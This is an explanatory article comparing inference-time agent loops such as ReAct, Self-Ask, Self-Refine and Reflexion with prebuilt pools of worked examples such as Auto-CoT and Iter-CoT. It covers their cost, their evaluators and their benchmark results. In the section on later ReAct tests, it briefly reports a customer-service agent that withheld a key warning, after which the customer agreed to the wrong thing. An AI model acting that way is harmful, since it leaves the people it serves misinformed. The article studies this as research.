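# Agent loops at inference time versus prebuilt pools of worked examples: cost and reliability in language-model reasoning

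## What are agent loops and demonstration pools?

Agent loops and demonstration pools are two ways to get better answers from a large language model on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Neither changes the model. An agent loop calls the model several times for one question and gives each call the results of the earlier ones. A demonstration pool is a stored set of worked examples, built before the questions arrive, that supplies examples for later prompts. The main difference between the two is when they use computation, and most of their other differences follow from that.

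### Calls, prompts and tokens

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. One request and its reply make up a call. Models read and write in tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words, though the count varies with the model and the language. Providers generally charge by the token, often at different rates for input and output. Some newer models, known as reasoning models, write a long internal chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI does not show that text as part of the answer, but bills it as output.

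A program that calls a model repeatedly has to keep track of what has happened so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent does this. The program sends a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command on the user's computer. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. The context window limits the total number of input and output tokens in any one call.

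### Examples in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that examples in a prompt can improve a model's accuracy. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (numbers set during training), with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot), without changing the parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The general phenomenon is called in-context learning, though "learning" may overstate it, since Brown and colleagues left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same terms and describes few-shot examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs.

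Examples that gave only a question and its answer turned out to work poorly on problems that need reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought. In their illustration, the model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with an example about tennis balls. When that example gave only its answer, 11, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer.

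The written steps themselves seem to matter. Wei and colleagues tested whether extra output alone would help by having the model write a row of dots before the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better. In 2022 the benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more; smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

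A worked example of this kind, with question, reasoning and answer, is a demonstration.

### One problem, two methods

The apple problem is small enough to work through with both methods. The loop here is the one from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a single model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. In this example, the first draft is wrong.

1. The first call contains the question. The reply is 27.
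2. The second call contains the question and the draft, and asks for feedback. The reply points out that using 20 of the 23 apples leaves 3, so 27 is too many.
3. The third call contains the question, the draft and the feedback, and asks for a revision. The reply is 3 + 6 = 9.
4. The fourth call asks for feedback on the new draft. The reply finds nothing wrong, and the loop stops.

That makes four calls for one small sum. A correct first draft would still have taken two, because the program needs a second call to check it. The program then starts the next question without reusing anything from this one.

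With a pool, somebody writes out the tennis-ball problem and its full solution before any questions arrive, probably along with a few other examples, and stores them. When the apple question arrives, a program places the stored examples in front of it and calls the model once. The model follows their pattern, writes out the two steps and answers 9. Nothing checks the answer. The next question, about train fares or candles, gets the same examples. For example, Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths problems. One of the four, GSM8K, is a collection of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions.

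In practice the two methods overlap more than the apple problem suggests. Madaan and colleagues put demonstrations in their loop's prompts, including examples of good feedback and good revisions. A builder can also use a loop to produce worked examples.

### Who decides whether an answer is right

At step 2 the model served as an evaluator, which is whatever is used to judge whether an answer is right. An evaluator can also be a program, such as one that runs new code against a set of tests, or a label, which is the known correct answer to a question. Research datasets come with labels, but most users' questions do not.

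An evaluator can pass a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or turn down a right one (a false rejection). In the apple example, a false acceptance at step 2 would have ended the loop with 27. False acceptances are common. On maths problems, Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Only 74.8% of its first drafts were right, so at least three-quarters of the wrong drafts must have passed. Self-Refine therefore improved maths results by at most 0.2 percentage points across three models, although it helped a good deal on tasks such as rewriting dialogue. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to 5 points or more.

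Labels are limited too, because they cover only the final answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 model solutions that had reached the right answer and found two that had done so by coincidence. The rate is low, but a builder who stores every solution with a correct answer will store some bad reasoning.

Self-consistency needs no evaluator. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model solve the same question many times independently and returned the most common answer. If five attempts at the apple problem end in 9, 27, 9, 9 and 3, the answer is 9. This works when correct attempts are more likely to agree with each other than mistaken ones are. With 40 attempts per question and the same eight demonstrations as before, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. A program must be able to check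 whether answers match, so the method is better suited to arithmetic than to essays.

Self-consistency also makes many attempts at a single question and takes a vote on the answer, but it is not an agent loop because no attempt sees any other. Anyone who credits a loop's improvement to its feedback has to show that voting with the same amount of compute would not have done as well.

### Before the query or after it

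In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) classify methods that use extra computation after a question arrives. Loops like Self-Refine are sequential because each step builds on the last, while self-consistency is parallel. Reasoning models are internal because they are trained to determine how long to reason. A demonstration pool requires most of its computation before any question arrives.

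An agent loop runs after the query arrives, so it can adapt to it. If a search returns nothing useful, the next call can try different words. Whoever builds a demonstration pool has to guess what sort of questions will come, but the cost of building it is spread over all later queries. If a pool costs as much to build as answering 1,000 queries and is used for 10,000, it adds a tenth of a query's cost to each.

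Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, measured the same trade-off in a different setting. They split maths problems into a background and a question, had the model make notes on the background alone, and then gave it those notes along with the question. On problems adapted from GSM8K, the model reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens after the question arrived. When ten questions shared one background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. That figure assumes that a token produced while the user waits costs ten times as much as one produced in advance, which favours advance work. The benefit was smaller for questions that were hard to predict from the background, and when the model could use enough tokens after the question arrived, it did slightly better without the advance notes.

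These notes concerned one particular background, not worked examples of other problems, so the numbers do not apply to demonstration pools, although the dependence on predictable questions probably does.

### The claim in the Iter-CoT paper

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024) explicitly contrast pools with agent loops in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thoughts Prompting with Iterative Bootstrapping in Large Language Models*. Their method, Iter-CoT, builds a pool automatically by having a model correct its own failed attempts at training questions. The paper first appeared in 2023, and a later revision added a short passage, Appendix A.4, on the agent loops Self-Refine, ReAct and Self-Ask. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions such as searches, and Self-Ask splits a question into smaller ones. Sun and colleagues argue that all three loops are slow and expensive because they typically need repeated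 calls to the model for every query. They say Iter-CoT prepares its pool in advance and adds no computation at inference, when the model answers queries.

The claim about the number of calls is correct, but "no added computation" holds only in comparison with other methods that put similar examples in the prompt. Sending examples with the question uses more input tokens in every call than sending the question alone.

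The larger problem is that Appendix A.4 contains an argument but no data. Sun and colleagues report no experiment comparing Iter-CoT with ReAct, Self-Ask or Self-Refine, so there are no figures for accuracy, token counts or running times. They tested Iter-CoT only against STaR, a related technique for generating worked solutions, and report 80.9% for Iter-CoT and 76.3% for STaR on GSM8K. The claim that a pool uses less compute per query therefore rests on how the methods work, which is a decent basis for it. But the paper has no evidence on whether a loop's extra calls produce enough additional correct answers to justify the extra compute.

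A proper comparison has to cover cost, error handling and reliance on the evaluator. Of these, Appendix A.4 addresses cost. A loop incurs its cost again with every query, and that cost can grow faster than the number of calls because later calls resend the earlier text. Bolin acknowledges that in Codex the total text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Prompt caching, which reuses text the model has already processed, avoids much of the resulting computation. A pool has a one-time build cost, plus an added cost on each query for the longer prompt.

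A wrong step in an agent loop affects one query, and a later call may still repair it, whereas a wrong demonstration can affect every query whose prompt includes it. Two stored examples in an earlier version of the Iter-CoT paper (2023) contain the false conclusions that a Toyota Prius needs an anchor to park and that Saint Augustine could have read *Hamlet*.

An agent loop that checks its own answers needs an evaluator while the user waits, usually for a question with no known answer. The builder of a demonstration pool can choose questions with known answers and check the solutions against them in advance, so the pool needs no evaluator once queries arrive. Without known answers, the builder, like the loop, must rely on a model's judgement, and Sun and colleagues call for an evaluator stronger than the model that will use the examples.

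## How do ReAct, Self-Ask and Self-Refine answer a single query?

A loop can help only if a later call to the model includes information that the first call lacked. In ReAct, that information is the result of an action, such as a search. In Self-Ask, it is the answer to a smaller question, and in Self-Refine, it is the model's own criticism of its draft. Reflexion, a fourth loop from the same period, retries a whole task with a written note on why the last attempt failed.

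| Loop | Calls for one query | What ends it | Outside information | Who judges the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One per step | The model submits an answer, or the steps run out | After each action | Nobody |
| Self-Ask | One without search; with search, one more than the number of follow-up questions | The model writes a final answer | Search results, if any | Nobody |
| Self-Refine | One, plus two per round | The feedback finds nothing to fix, or the rounds run out | None | The same model |
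| Reflexion | Every call of every attempt, plus one per note | The evaluator passes an attempt, or the attempts run out | After each action, and from the evaluator | A label, a program or a model |

### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extends an ordinary agent, in which a model picks actions and receives observations. At step t, the prompt holds the history c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t) of observations o and actions a, and the model picks its next action from a fixed set A. *ReAct* adds L, the set of all possible text, to A. An action from L is a thought. It does nothing outside the prompt and brings back no observation, but it stays in the prompt for later calls.

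For factual questions, ReAct allows the model three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or five similar titles if the article doesn't exist. "Lookup" finds the next sentence on the page containing a given string, and "finish" submits an answer. Suppose the question is when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born.

1. The first call contains the question. The model writes a thought (it needs the author first) and an action, a search for the book. The program runs the search and adds the result, which names John Boyne, to the prompt.
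2. In the second call the model notes that it now needs Boyne's year of birth and searches for him. The program adds the opening of that article, which gives 1971.
3. In the third call the model submits 1971.

That makes three calls and two searches. Nothing checks the answer before the user sees it. Yao and colleagues capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia articles, and at five on FEVER, where the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim. They found that more steps did not help.

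With PaLM, ReAct got 27.4% of HotpotQA questions right. That was better than the same loop without thoughts (25.7%) but worse than a single chain of thought with no access to Wikipedia (29.4%). On FEVER, ReAct beat the chain of thought by 60.9% to 56.3%.

ReAct and chain-of-thought also failed in different ways. Yao and colleagues read a sample of HotpotQA runs and found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thought and action, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and unhelpful searches caused another 23%. It therefore made sense to combine the methods. When ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the program switched to self-consistency, and accuracy reached 35.1%, against 33.4% for self-consistency alone.

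ReAct did much better relative to its rivals on tasks that require action. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, an agent types commands such as "take paper 2" to do jobs like heating food. The model writes thoughts only occasionally here, but each thought is a separate step, so one task can need dozens of calls. ReAct completed 71% of 134 games, while the loop without thoughts completed 45%. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) gives ReAct's score with a version of GPT-3 as 78.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct had a success rate of 40.0%, compared with 30.1% for the loop without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

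### Self-Ask and the compositionality gap

Press and colleagues, who proposed Self-Ask in 2022, had tested GPT-3 models on questions that required two facts. The models often knew both facts but still got the combined question wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write such a question as g(f(x)). In the Boyne example, x is the book, f gives its author and g gives an author's year of birth. The compositionality gap is how often the model gets g(f(x)) wrong when it gets each step right separately.

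The gap shrinks in larger models but does not close. Khandelwal and Pavlick asked models for immediate answers on four kinds of two-step problem and measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. The gap did not shrink between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. Reasoning models had smaller gaps, but the improvement varied. The gap was 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

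The second step seems to be the weak one. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), larger models show clearer signs of working out the intermediate fact but are hardly any better at the next step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise cites evidence that a model can retrieve the intermediate fact in its early layers and then fail to use it in later ones. In one experiment, researchers copied a later layer's internal state back into an earlier layer, in effect giving the model a second pass. This recovered the right answer in up to 66% of failed queries.

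Self-Ask gives the model a second pass by having it write down the intermediate fact. Asked about the Boyne book, the model writes a follow-up question, "Who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*?", and answers it. It then asks when John Boyne was born, answers 1971, and gives that as the final answer. The second follow-up does not mention the book, so answering it takes only one step of recall.

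Without a search engine, the model can write the follow-up questions, their answers and the final answer in a single reply, so Self-Ask is a structured chain of thought. With a search engine, the program stops the model after each follow-up question, runs the search and inserts the result as the intermediate answer, so two follow-ups take three model calls. Sun and colleagues' complaint about repeated calls applies to Self-Ask with search, and much less to the plain version.

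### Self-Refine

The apple problem in the previous section showed Self-Refine at work. Madaan and colleagues define it with three equations, in which M is the model, x the query, and ‖ means joining pieces of text:

- Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- Feedback: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)
- Rewrite: y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

Each p is a prompt with its own examples. The draft takes one call and each round of feedback and rewriting takes two, so three rounds take seven calls and Self-Refine's maximum of four rounds takes nine. The rewriting prompt includes every earlier draft and criticism so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake, but no step adds new information from an outside source.

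In one Self-Refine example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The feedback says that this is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which the rewrite uses. Self-Refine raised the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. The gain was larger on a task that required writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words, where the score rose from 15% to 45%. In dialogue, GPT-4's refined reply beat its first draft in 74.6% of comparisons. The gain was near zero only on maths.

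A likely reason for the difference is that some flaws are easier to see than others. A missing word is obvious when the draft is checked against the list, but finding a wrong step in a plausible solution can be as hard as solving the problem. The content of the feedback mattered too. When reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback, and zero when it rewrote with no feedback. On code, the corresponding scores were 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%, so most of the benefit there did not depend on specific criticism. Most of the improvement came early. On the required-words task, the average score across three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, then to 46.7 after the second and 49.7 after the third.

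### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) puts another loop around ReAct or a chain of thought. The model attempts the task, and an evaluator passes or fails the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model reads the full record of it, or trajectory, and writes a short note on what went wrong. The program then restarts the task with the note in the prompt. It keeps only the last one to three notes to save space.

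In one ALFWorld run, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, then found the mug on desk 1, next to a lamp. It took the mug to desk 2, wrongly wrote that it had found a lamp there, and tried twice to use it, without effect. In its note afterwards, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. That diagnosis is doubtful, since it had already stood in front of both. But the note also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt the agent went straight there and finished in a few steps. This only works because the simulator puts everything back where it was. An agent that has sent an email or cancelled an order usually can't start over.

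Three attempts at a seven-step ReAct run take 23 calls, 21 for the steps and two for the notes. Using a model as the evaluator adds more calls.

Shinn and colleagues used a different evaluator for each kind of task, which matters a good deal for how to read the results:

- **ALFWorld:** A simple rule failed any attempt that took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. Reflexion completed 130 of 134 games over 12 rounds of attempts, 22 percentage points more than ReAct with plain retries.
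- **HotpotQA:** The program compared each answer with the label and allowed another attempt only if it was wrong. On 100 questions, GPT-4 with ReAct went from 39% to 51%.
- **Programming:** The model wrote its own tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 went from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

A user whose question has no known answer cannot get the HotpotQA gain. Retrying only wrong answers also cannot lower a score. Still, the notes helped, because retrying without them fixed none of the questions that had failed the first time. The drop on MBPP came from false acceptances. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

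On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 improved only with both tests and notes. It solved 60% in one attempt, 60% with tests but no notes, 52% with notes but no tests, and 68% with both. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the notes were not helping.

### The examples inside the loops

All four loops usually have hand-written demonstrations in their prompts. Yao and colleagues wrote six complete runs for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and found that adding more did not help. Shinn and colleagues reused ReAct's ALFWorld examples, and for HotpotQA they added two examples of how to write a note. Self-Ask prompts include worked examples of follow-up questions.

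For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues wrote a small pool of example runs for the agent loop, three for each of six task types. Each prompt contained two runs of the same type as the query. *StateAct* (2024) reports that these examples average 590 to 935 tokens, depending on the task, so a pair adds more than a thousand tokens to every call.

The choice of examples made a large difference even in the original experiments. Yao and colleagues tried all six ordered pairs of the three examples. The best pair scored the 71% reported above, the average was 57%, and the worst pair scored 48%, which still beat the best result without thoughts. They took this as evidence that ReAct is robust to the choice of prompt, but 23 points is a wide spread when all the examples come from the same type of task.

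### The *Brittle Foundations* study

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested whether ReAct's success came from its thoughts or from its examples. They altered the examples in the original ALFWorld prompts but kept the queries and the simulator the same. To test the role of thoughts, they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example or replaced them with an irrelevant line such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". To test the role of similarity between example and query, they replaced one or both examples with runs from a different type of task.

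The published version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, adds a comparison with no thoughts. The table gives its success rates in per cent. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60 each, a number kept low to save money.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
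| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example of another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The last row shows the main result. When neither example matched the type of task, every model failed almost completely, even though the tasks are set in the same household and share most of their commands. In the 2024 version, success rates ranged from 0 to 6.6%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the examples rather than reason from them.

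The evidence about thoughts is less uniform than the conclusion drawn from it. GPT-4 did far better without thoughts, and all three GPT models did better with the thoughts gathered at the start. But Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30% when the thoughts were irrelevant, so their content probably mattered for that model. With only 60 games, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, which could account for several of the smaller differences. The thoughts often didn't help the models choose a valid command anyway. GPT-3.5-Instruct followed 40% of them with an invalid one.

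Missing commands may also explain part of the collapse. The GPT prompts had no list of valid commands, so the models had to learn them from the examples. In five of the six pairings that Bhambri and colleagues list, the examples seem to lack a command that the query needs. For instance, a model that had to heat something saw only examples of putting things down. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) found that listing the valid actions changed success rates by roughly 10 to 20% on ALFWorld and a similar simulation. That effect is sizeable, but much too small to explain the whole fall from 57% to 7%.

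Two further tests are better evidence that GPT-3.5-Instruct could not adapt an example, because the examples contained every command it needed. When the examples showed it how to put away one object and it had to put away two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When they showed it how to heat an object and put it somewhere, and it only had to put an object somewhere, its success rate fell from 18% to zero.

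Another of their tests, which replaced the names of objects in the examples with synonyms, is weaker than it looks. GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 1.6%, but the replacement also changed letters inside other words. In the example prompt that Bhambri and colleagues print, "potato" became "saucepanato" and the command "open" became "oballpointpen". A model that copied this command would fail for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

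On WebShop, none of the prompts reached 10%, compared with 40% in the original paper. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen queries were less similar to the example. This explanation is not very convincing, since Yao and colleagues also used a single example for 500 varied shopping requests.

### Later tests of ReAct

Results with newer models depend heavily on whether the model sticks to the required format, so a score of zero is weak evidence of how well a model plans. In tests by Bhambri and colleagues, GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld, with and without thoughts, because it added explanations that the simulator could not read. *ReSpAct* (2024), which used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, reports an average of 79.4% for ReAct on 134 ALFWorld games. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), ReAct completed 61% of games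 with Qwen3-235B but has no score with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, which got stuck repeating malformed commands.

Whether thoughts help seems to depend on the task and the model. *ReflAct* (2025) proposes a different kind of thought, in which the agent states its current situation and goal. This beat acting without thoughts by 77.9% on ALFWorld, and beat ReAct by 36.4%. If both are relative gains over the same set of models, ReAct's thoughts improved performance by about 30%, contrary to what Bhambri and colleagues found for GPT-4.

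On tasks involving tools and conversation, the benefit has mostly been small. *ToolSandbox* (2024) tested four GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and ReAct prompting changed each score by less than one point. According to the paper, this is likely because the models could already recover from errors and check things with the user, so extra reasoning had little to add.

*Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without ReAct-style thoughts on simulated customer service. With thoughts, GPT-5's score rose from 72.2% to 73.9% on retail tasks and from 50% to 52% on airline tasks, a difference of one airline task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not change. Qwen3-30B's fell from 54.4% to 22.6% on retail tasks but rose 6 points on airline tasks. The study also found that agents required to think before acting generally told customers less. One such agent failed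 to warn a customer that the shop could not cancel just one item from an order, and the customer then agreed to the wrong thing.

These later tests compare ways of prompting an agent but do not vary how closely the examples match the query. The evidence that ReAct depends on similar examples therefore still comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

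## How is a pool of worked examples built?

A demonstration pool needs questions, sound reasoning for each one, and a rule for choosing which examples go into a prompt. In the first experiments, people supplied all three by hand. Most later methods have the model write the reasoning, which saves labor but requires a way to handle the model's mistakes.

Writing eight examples, as Wei and colleagues did for maths, is quick, but it is harder to know which eight will work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, point out that on one symbolic task in Wei and colleagues' study, examples by different annotators produced accuracies up to 28.2 percentage points apart. The order of the examples can matter too. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, tried the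 eight examples in ten random orders. With a version of GPT-3, the worst order scored 59.8% on GSM8K, against a reported average of 63.1%.

### Auto-CoT

Zhang and colleagues wanted to build the pool without a human writer. Many models write out their reasoning if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", so a model can produce its own demonstrations. Some of these will be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that the builder has no labels to check them against.

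Researchers first tried giving the model the examples most similar to each query. They tested a version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. Accuracy was 82.8% with similar questions and model-written reasoning, 86.2% with randomly chosen questions, and 91.7% with hand-written examples.

In one case, the model repeated a mistake from examples similar to the query. The query asked how long a chef would need to cook the rest of 15 potatoes after cooking 8, if each takes 9 minutes. The similar examples were also about a chef with some potatoes left to cook, and in each of them the model had calculated the time for all the potatoes. It did the same for the query and answered 135 minutes. With random examples, about photo albums and a restaurant bill, it correctly answered 63 minutes, even though the restaurant example contained a different mistake.

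Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity". Without examples, the model got 128 of the 600 questions wrong. It still got 46.9% of those wrong when it saw similar examples, compared with 25.8% when it saw random ones.

They blamed errors in the examples' reasoning, because choosing similar examples did not lower accuracy on two datasets where people had written the reasoning. On GSM8K, accuracy was 48.0% with similar examples and 47.6% with random ones. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it was 39.7% and 36.2%. This evidence is fairly weak, because the differences come to about five questions on GSM8K and nine on AQuA, and the comparison changes the dataset as well as the source of the reasoning.

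The model's mistakes also tended to fall on the same kinds of question. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the MultiArith questions into eight groups by similarity, the model got 52.3% of one group wrong, compared with 21.3% overall. A query from that group would bring in several examples with the same error. Auto-CoT therefore takes one example from each group:

1. A program converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar vectors.
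2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into k clusters, where k is the number of examples wanted (eight for most datasets).
3. Starting with the question nearest the centre of each cluster, the model writes out its reasoning step by step.
4. The program keeps the first question of at most 60 tokens whose reasoning has at most five steps.
5. The k examples go in front of every query.

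If all the model's mistakes fell in one cluster, at most one of the eight examples would be wrong. Mistakes are rarely that concentrated, but the length limits also help exclude wrong examples, since wrong reasoning is often long.

Auto-CoT averaged 71.7% over ten datasets with GPT-3, compared with 70.6% for hand-written examples and 63.8% for step-by-step reasoning without examples. Auto-CoT had the advantage of making new examples for each dataset, while five of the six arithmetic datasets shared the same hand-written set. Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, repeated the comparison with the newer GPT-3.5, and hand-written examples scored higher, with 80.9% against 79.2% for Auto-CoT.

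Jin and Lu thought Auto-CoT's examples were too varied in style. In their method, ECHO, the model rewrites each example, given the others as context, until they follow much the same pattern. One round of rewriting brought the average to 80.9%, the same as the hand-written examples. Four rounds with a larger starting set reached 82.0%, but that was the best-scoring setting on the same test questions, so 80.9% is probably the fairer result.

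Auto-CoT also assumes that the builder has the questions users will ask, because it clusters the test questions. Zhang and colleagues tested a version for questions that arrive in batches of 30. The model answers the first batch without examples, and its answers become the pool for the next. From the second batch on, accuracy was about the same as with hand-written examples. It is harder for one pool to serve very different questions. ECHO's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.1% to 74.2% when Jin and Lu built one set of examples from a mixture of maths problems and yes-or-no commonsense questions.

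### How Iter-CoT builds its pool

Auto-CoT tries to avoid wrong examples, whereas Iter-CoT, described in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thoughts Prompting with Iterative Bootstrapping in Large Language Models*, has the model correct them. Iter-CoT uses a training set and an evaluator that compares answers with labels or, if there are no labels, uses GPT-4 to judge the answers.

1. **First answers.** The model answers the training questions step by step, without examples, and the evaluator picks out the wrong answers.
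2. **Revision.** The program tells the model that its answer is not right and asks it to think more carefully. It repeats this in the same conversation until the evaluator accepts the answer.
3. **Summary.** The program asks for the complete reasoning and the final answer once more. The model can still see its failed attempts at this point.
4. **Storage.** The evaluator checks the answer again. If it passes, the question and the summary go into the pool.
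5. **Inference.** The program draws a few examples from the pool at random, eight in the case of GSM8K, and places the same ones before every test question.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to an agent loop that runs in advance.

In one of the paper's cases, Jolyn is 2 months older than Therese, Therese is 5 months older than Aivo, and Leon is 2 months older than Aivo. The question is how much older Jolyn is than Leon. The model's plain step-by-step answer set up the right equations but wrongly concluded that the difference was 2 months. The final Iter-CoT reasoning expressed Jolyn's age as A + 7 and Leon's as A + 2, where A is Aivo's age, and got 5 months.

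This procedure favours questions that are hard but answerable, because those the model gets right straight away need no revision and those it never gets right cannot enter the pool. Sun and colleagues wanted examples of medium difficulty because short, simple ones did badly on questions that take many steps, while very long ones did badly on easy questions. Shum and colleagues found the same with nine-step examples, and got better results from a mixture of lengths. Auto-CoT instead favours short reasoning, but without labels a builder has few other signs that an answer is right.

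Sun and colleagues tested how much each part of the procedure adds, using GPT-3.5-turbo on three datasets: GSM8K, date calculations, and joining the last letters of several words. Average accuracy was 71.4% with examples that the model had solved at the first attempt, and 73.5% with examples that it had first got wrong and then solved by simply trying again several times. Revising the wrong attempts in conversation raised accuracy to 76.3%, and adding the summary raised it to 79.1%. The choice of question, the revision and the summary each seem to add two or three points, though the exact sizes may not be reliable.

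In this test Iter-CoT scored 71.3% on the date questions, but it scored 78.6% on the same dataset in the main results, so chance may account for some of the differences.

### The revision experiment

Sun and colleagues also measured how many wrong answers the model could repair. The model answered 4,089 of the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K correctly on the first attempt (54.7%). One round of revision raised the number to 4,898, and it levelled off at 5,726 (76.6%) after six rounds.

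They conclude that models can correct their errors autonomously given hints and context, but much of the improvement came from the hint. It was that the answer was incorrect, and it came from the labels, as in Reflexion's HotpotQA test, so the model never had to find its own mistakes. Some of the 1,637 extra correct answers may also be lucky second guesses. A builder with a labelled training set can use this kind of help, but the experiment does not show that a model can correct itself unaided.

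### Iter-CoT's results

The main results come from GPT-3.5-turbo and are now mostly of historical interest. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Random" means model-written reasoning for randomly chosen questions, with no check on the answers. "Without labels" means that GPT-4 was the evaluator.

| Dataset | Random | Hand-written | Iter-CoT without labels | Iter-CoT with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
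| GSM8K (maths) | 72.6 | 74.9 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| AQuA (maths) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| AddSub (maths) | 89.9 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| SingleEq (maths) | 95.9 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 82.0 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| ASDiv (maths) | 88.6 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CSQA (commonsense) | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 58.7 | 66.1 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| Date Understanding | 64.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
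| Letter Concatenation | 73.2 | 74.2 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Average | 75.4 | 77.7 | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Nearly all of the gain over hand-written examples comes from GSM8K, AQuA, and the date and letter datasets. On the other six datasets, the version with labels scores less than a point higher on average, and on StrategyQA it scores lower than the hand-written examples.

The scores also make the method look somewhat better than it is. For seven of the ten datasets, Sun and colleagues used the examples from whichever number of revision rounds performed best. They probably measured this on the test questions, in which case part of the lead comes from choosing the best result after testing. The version without labels also had help from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one answering the questions.

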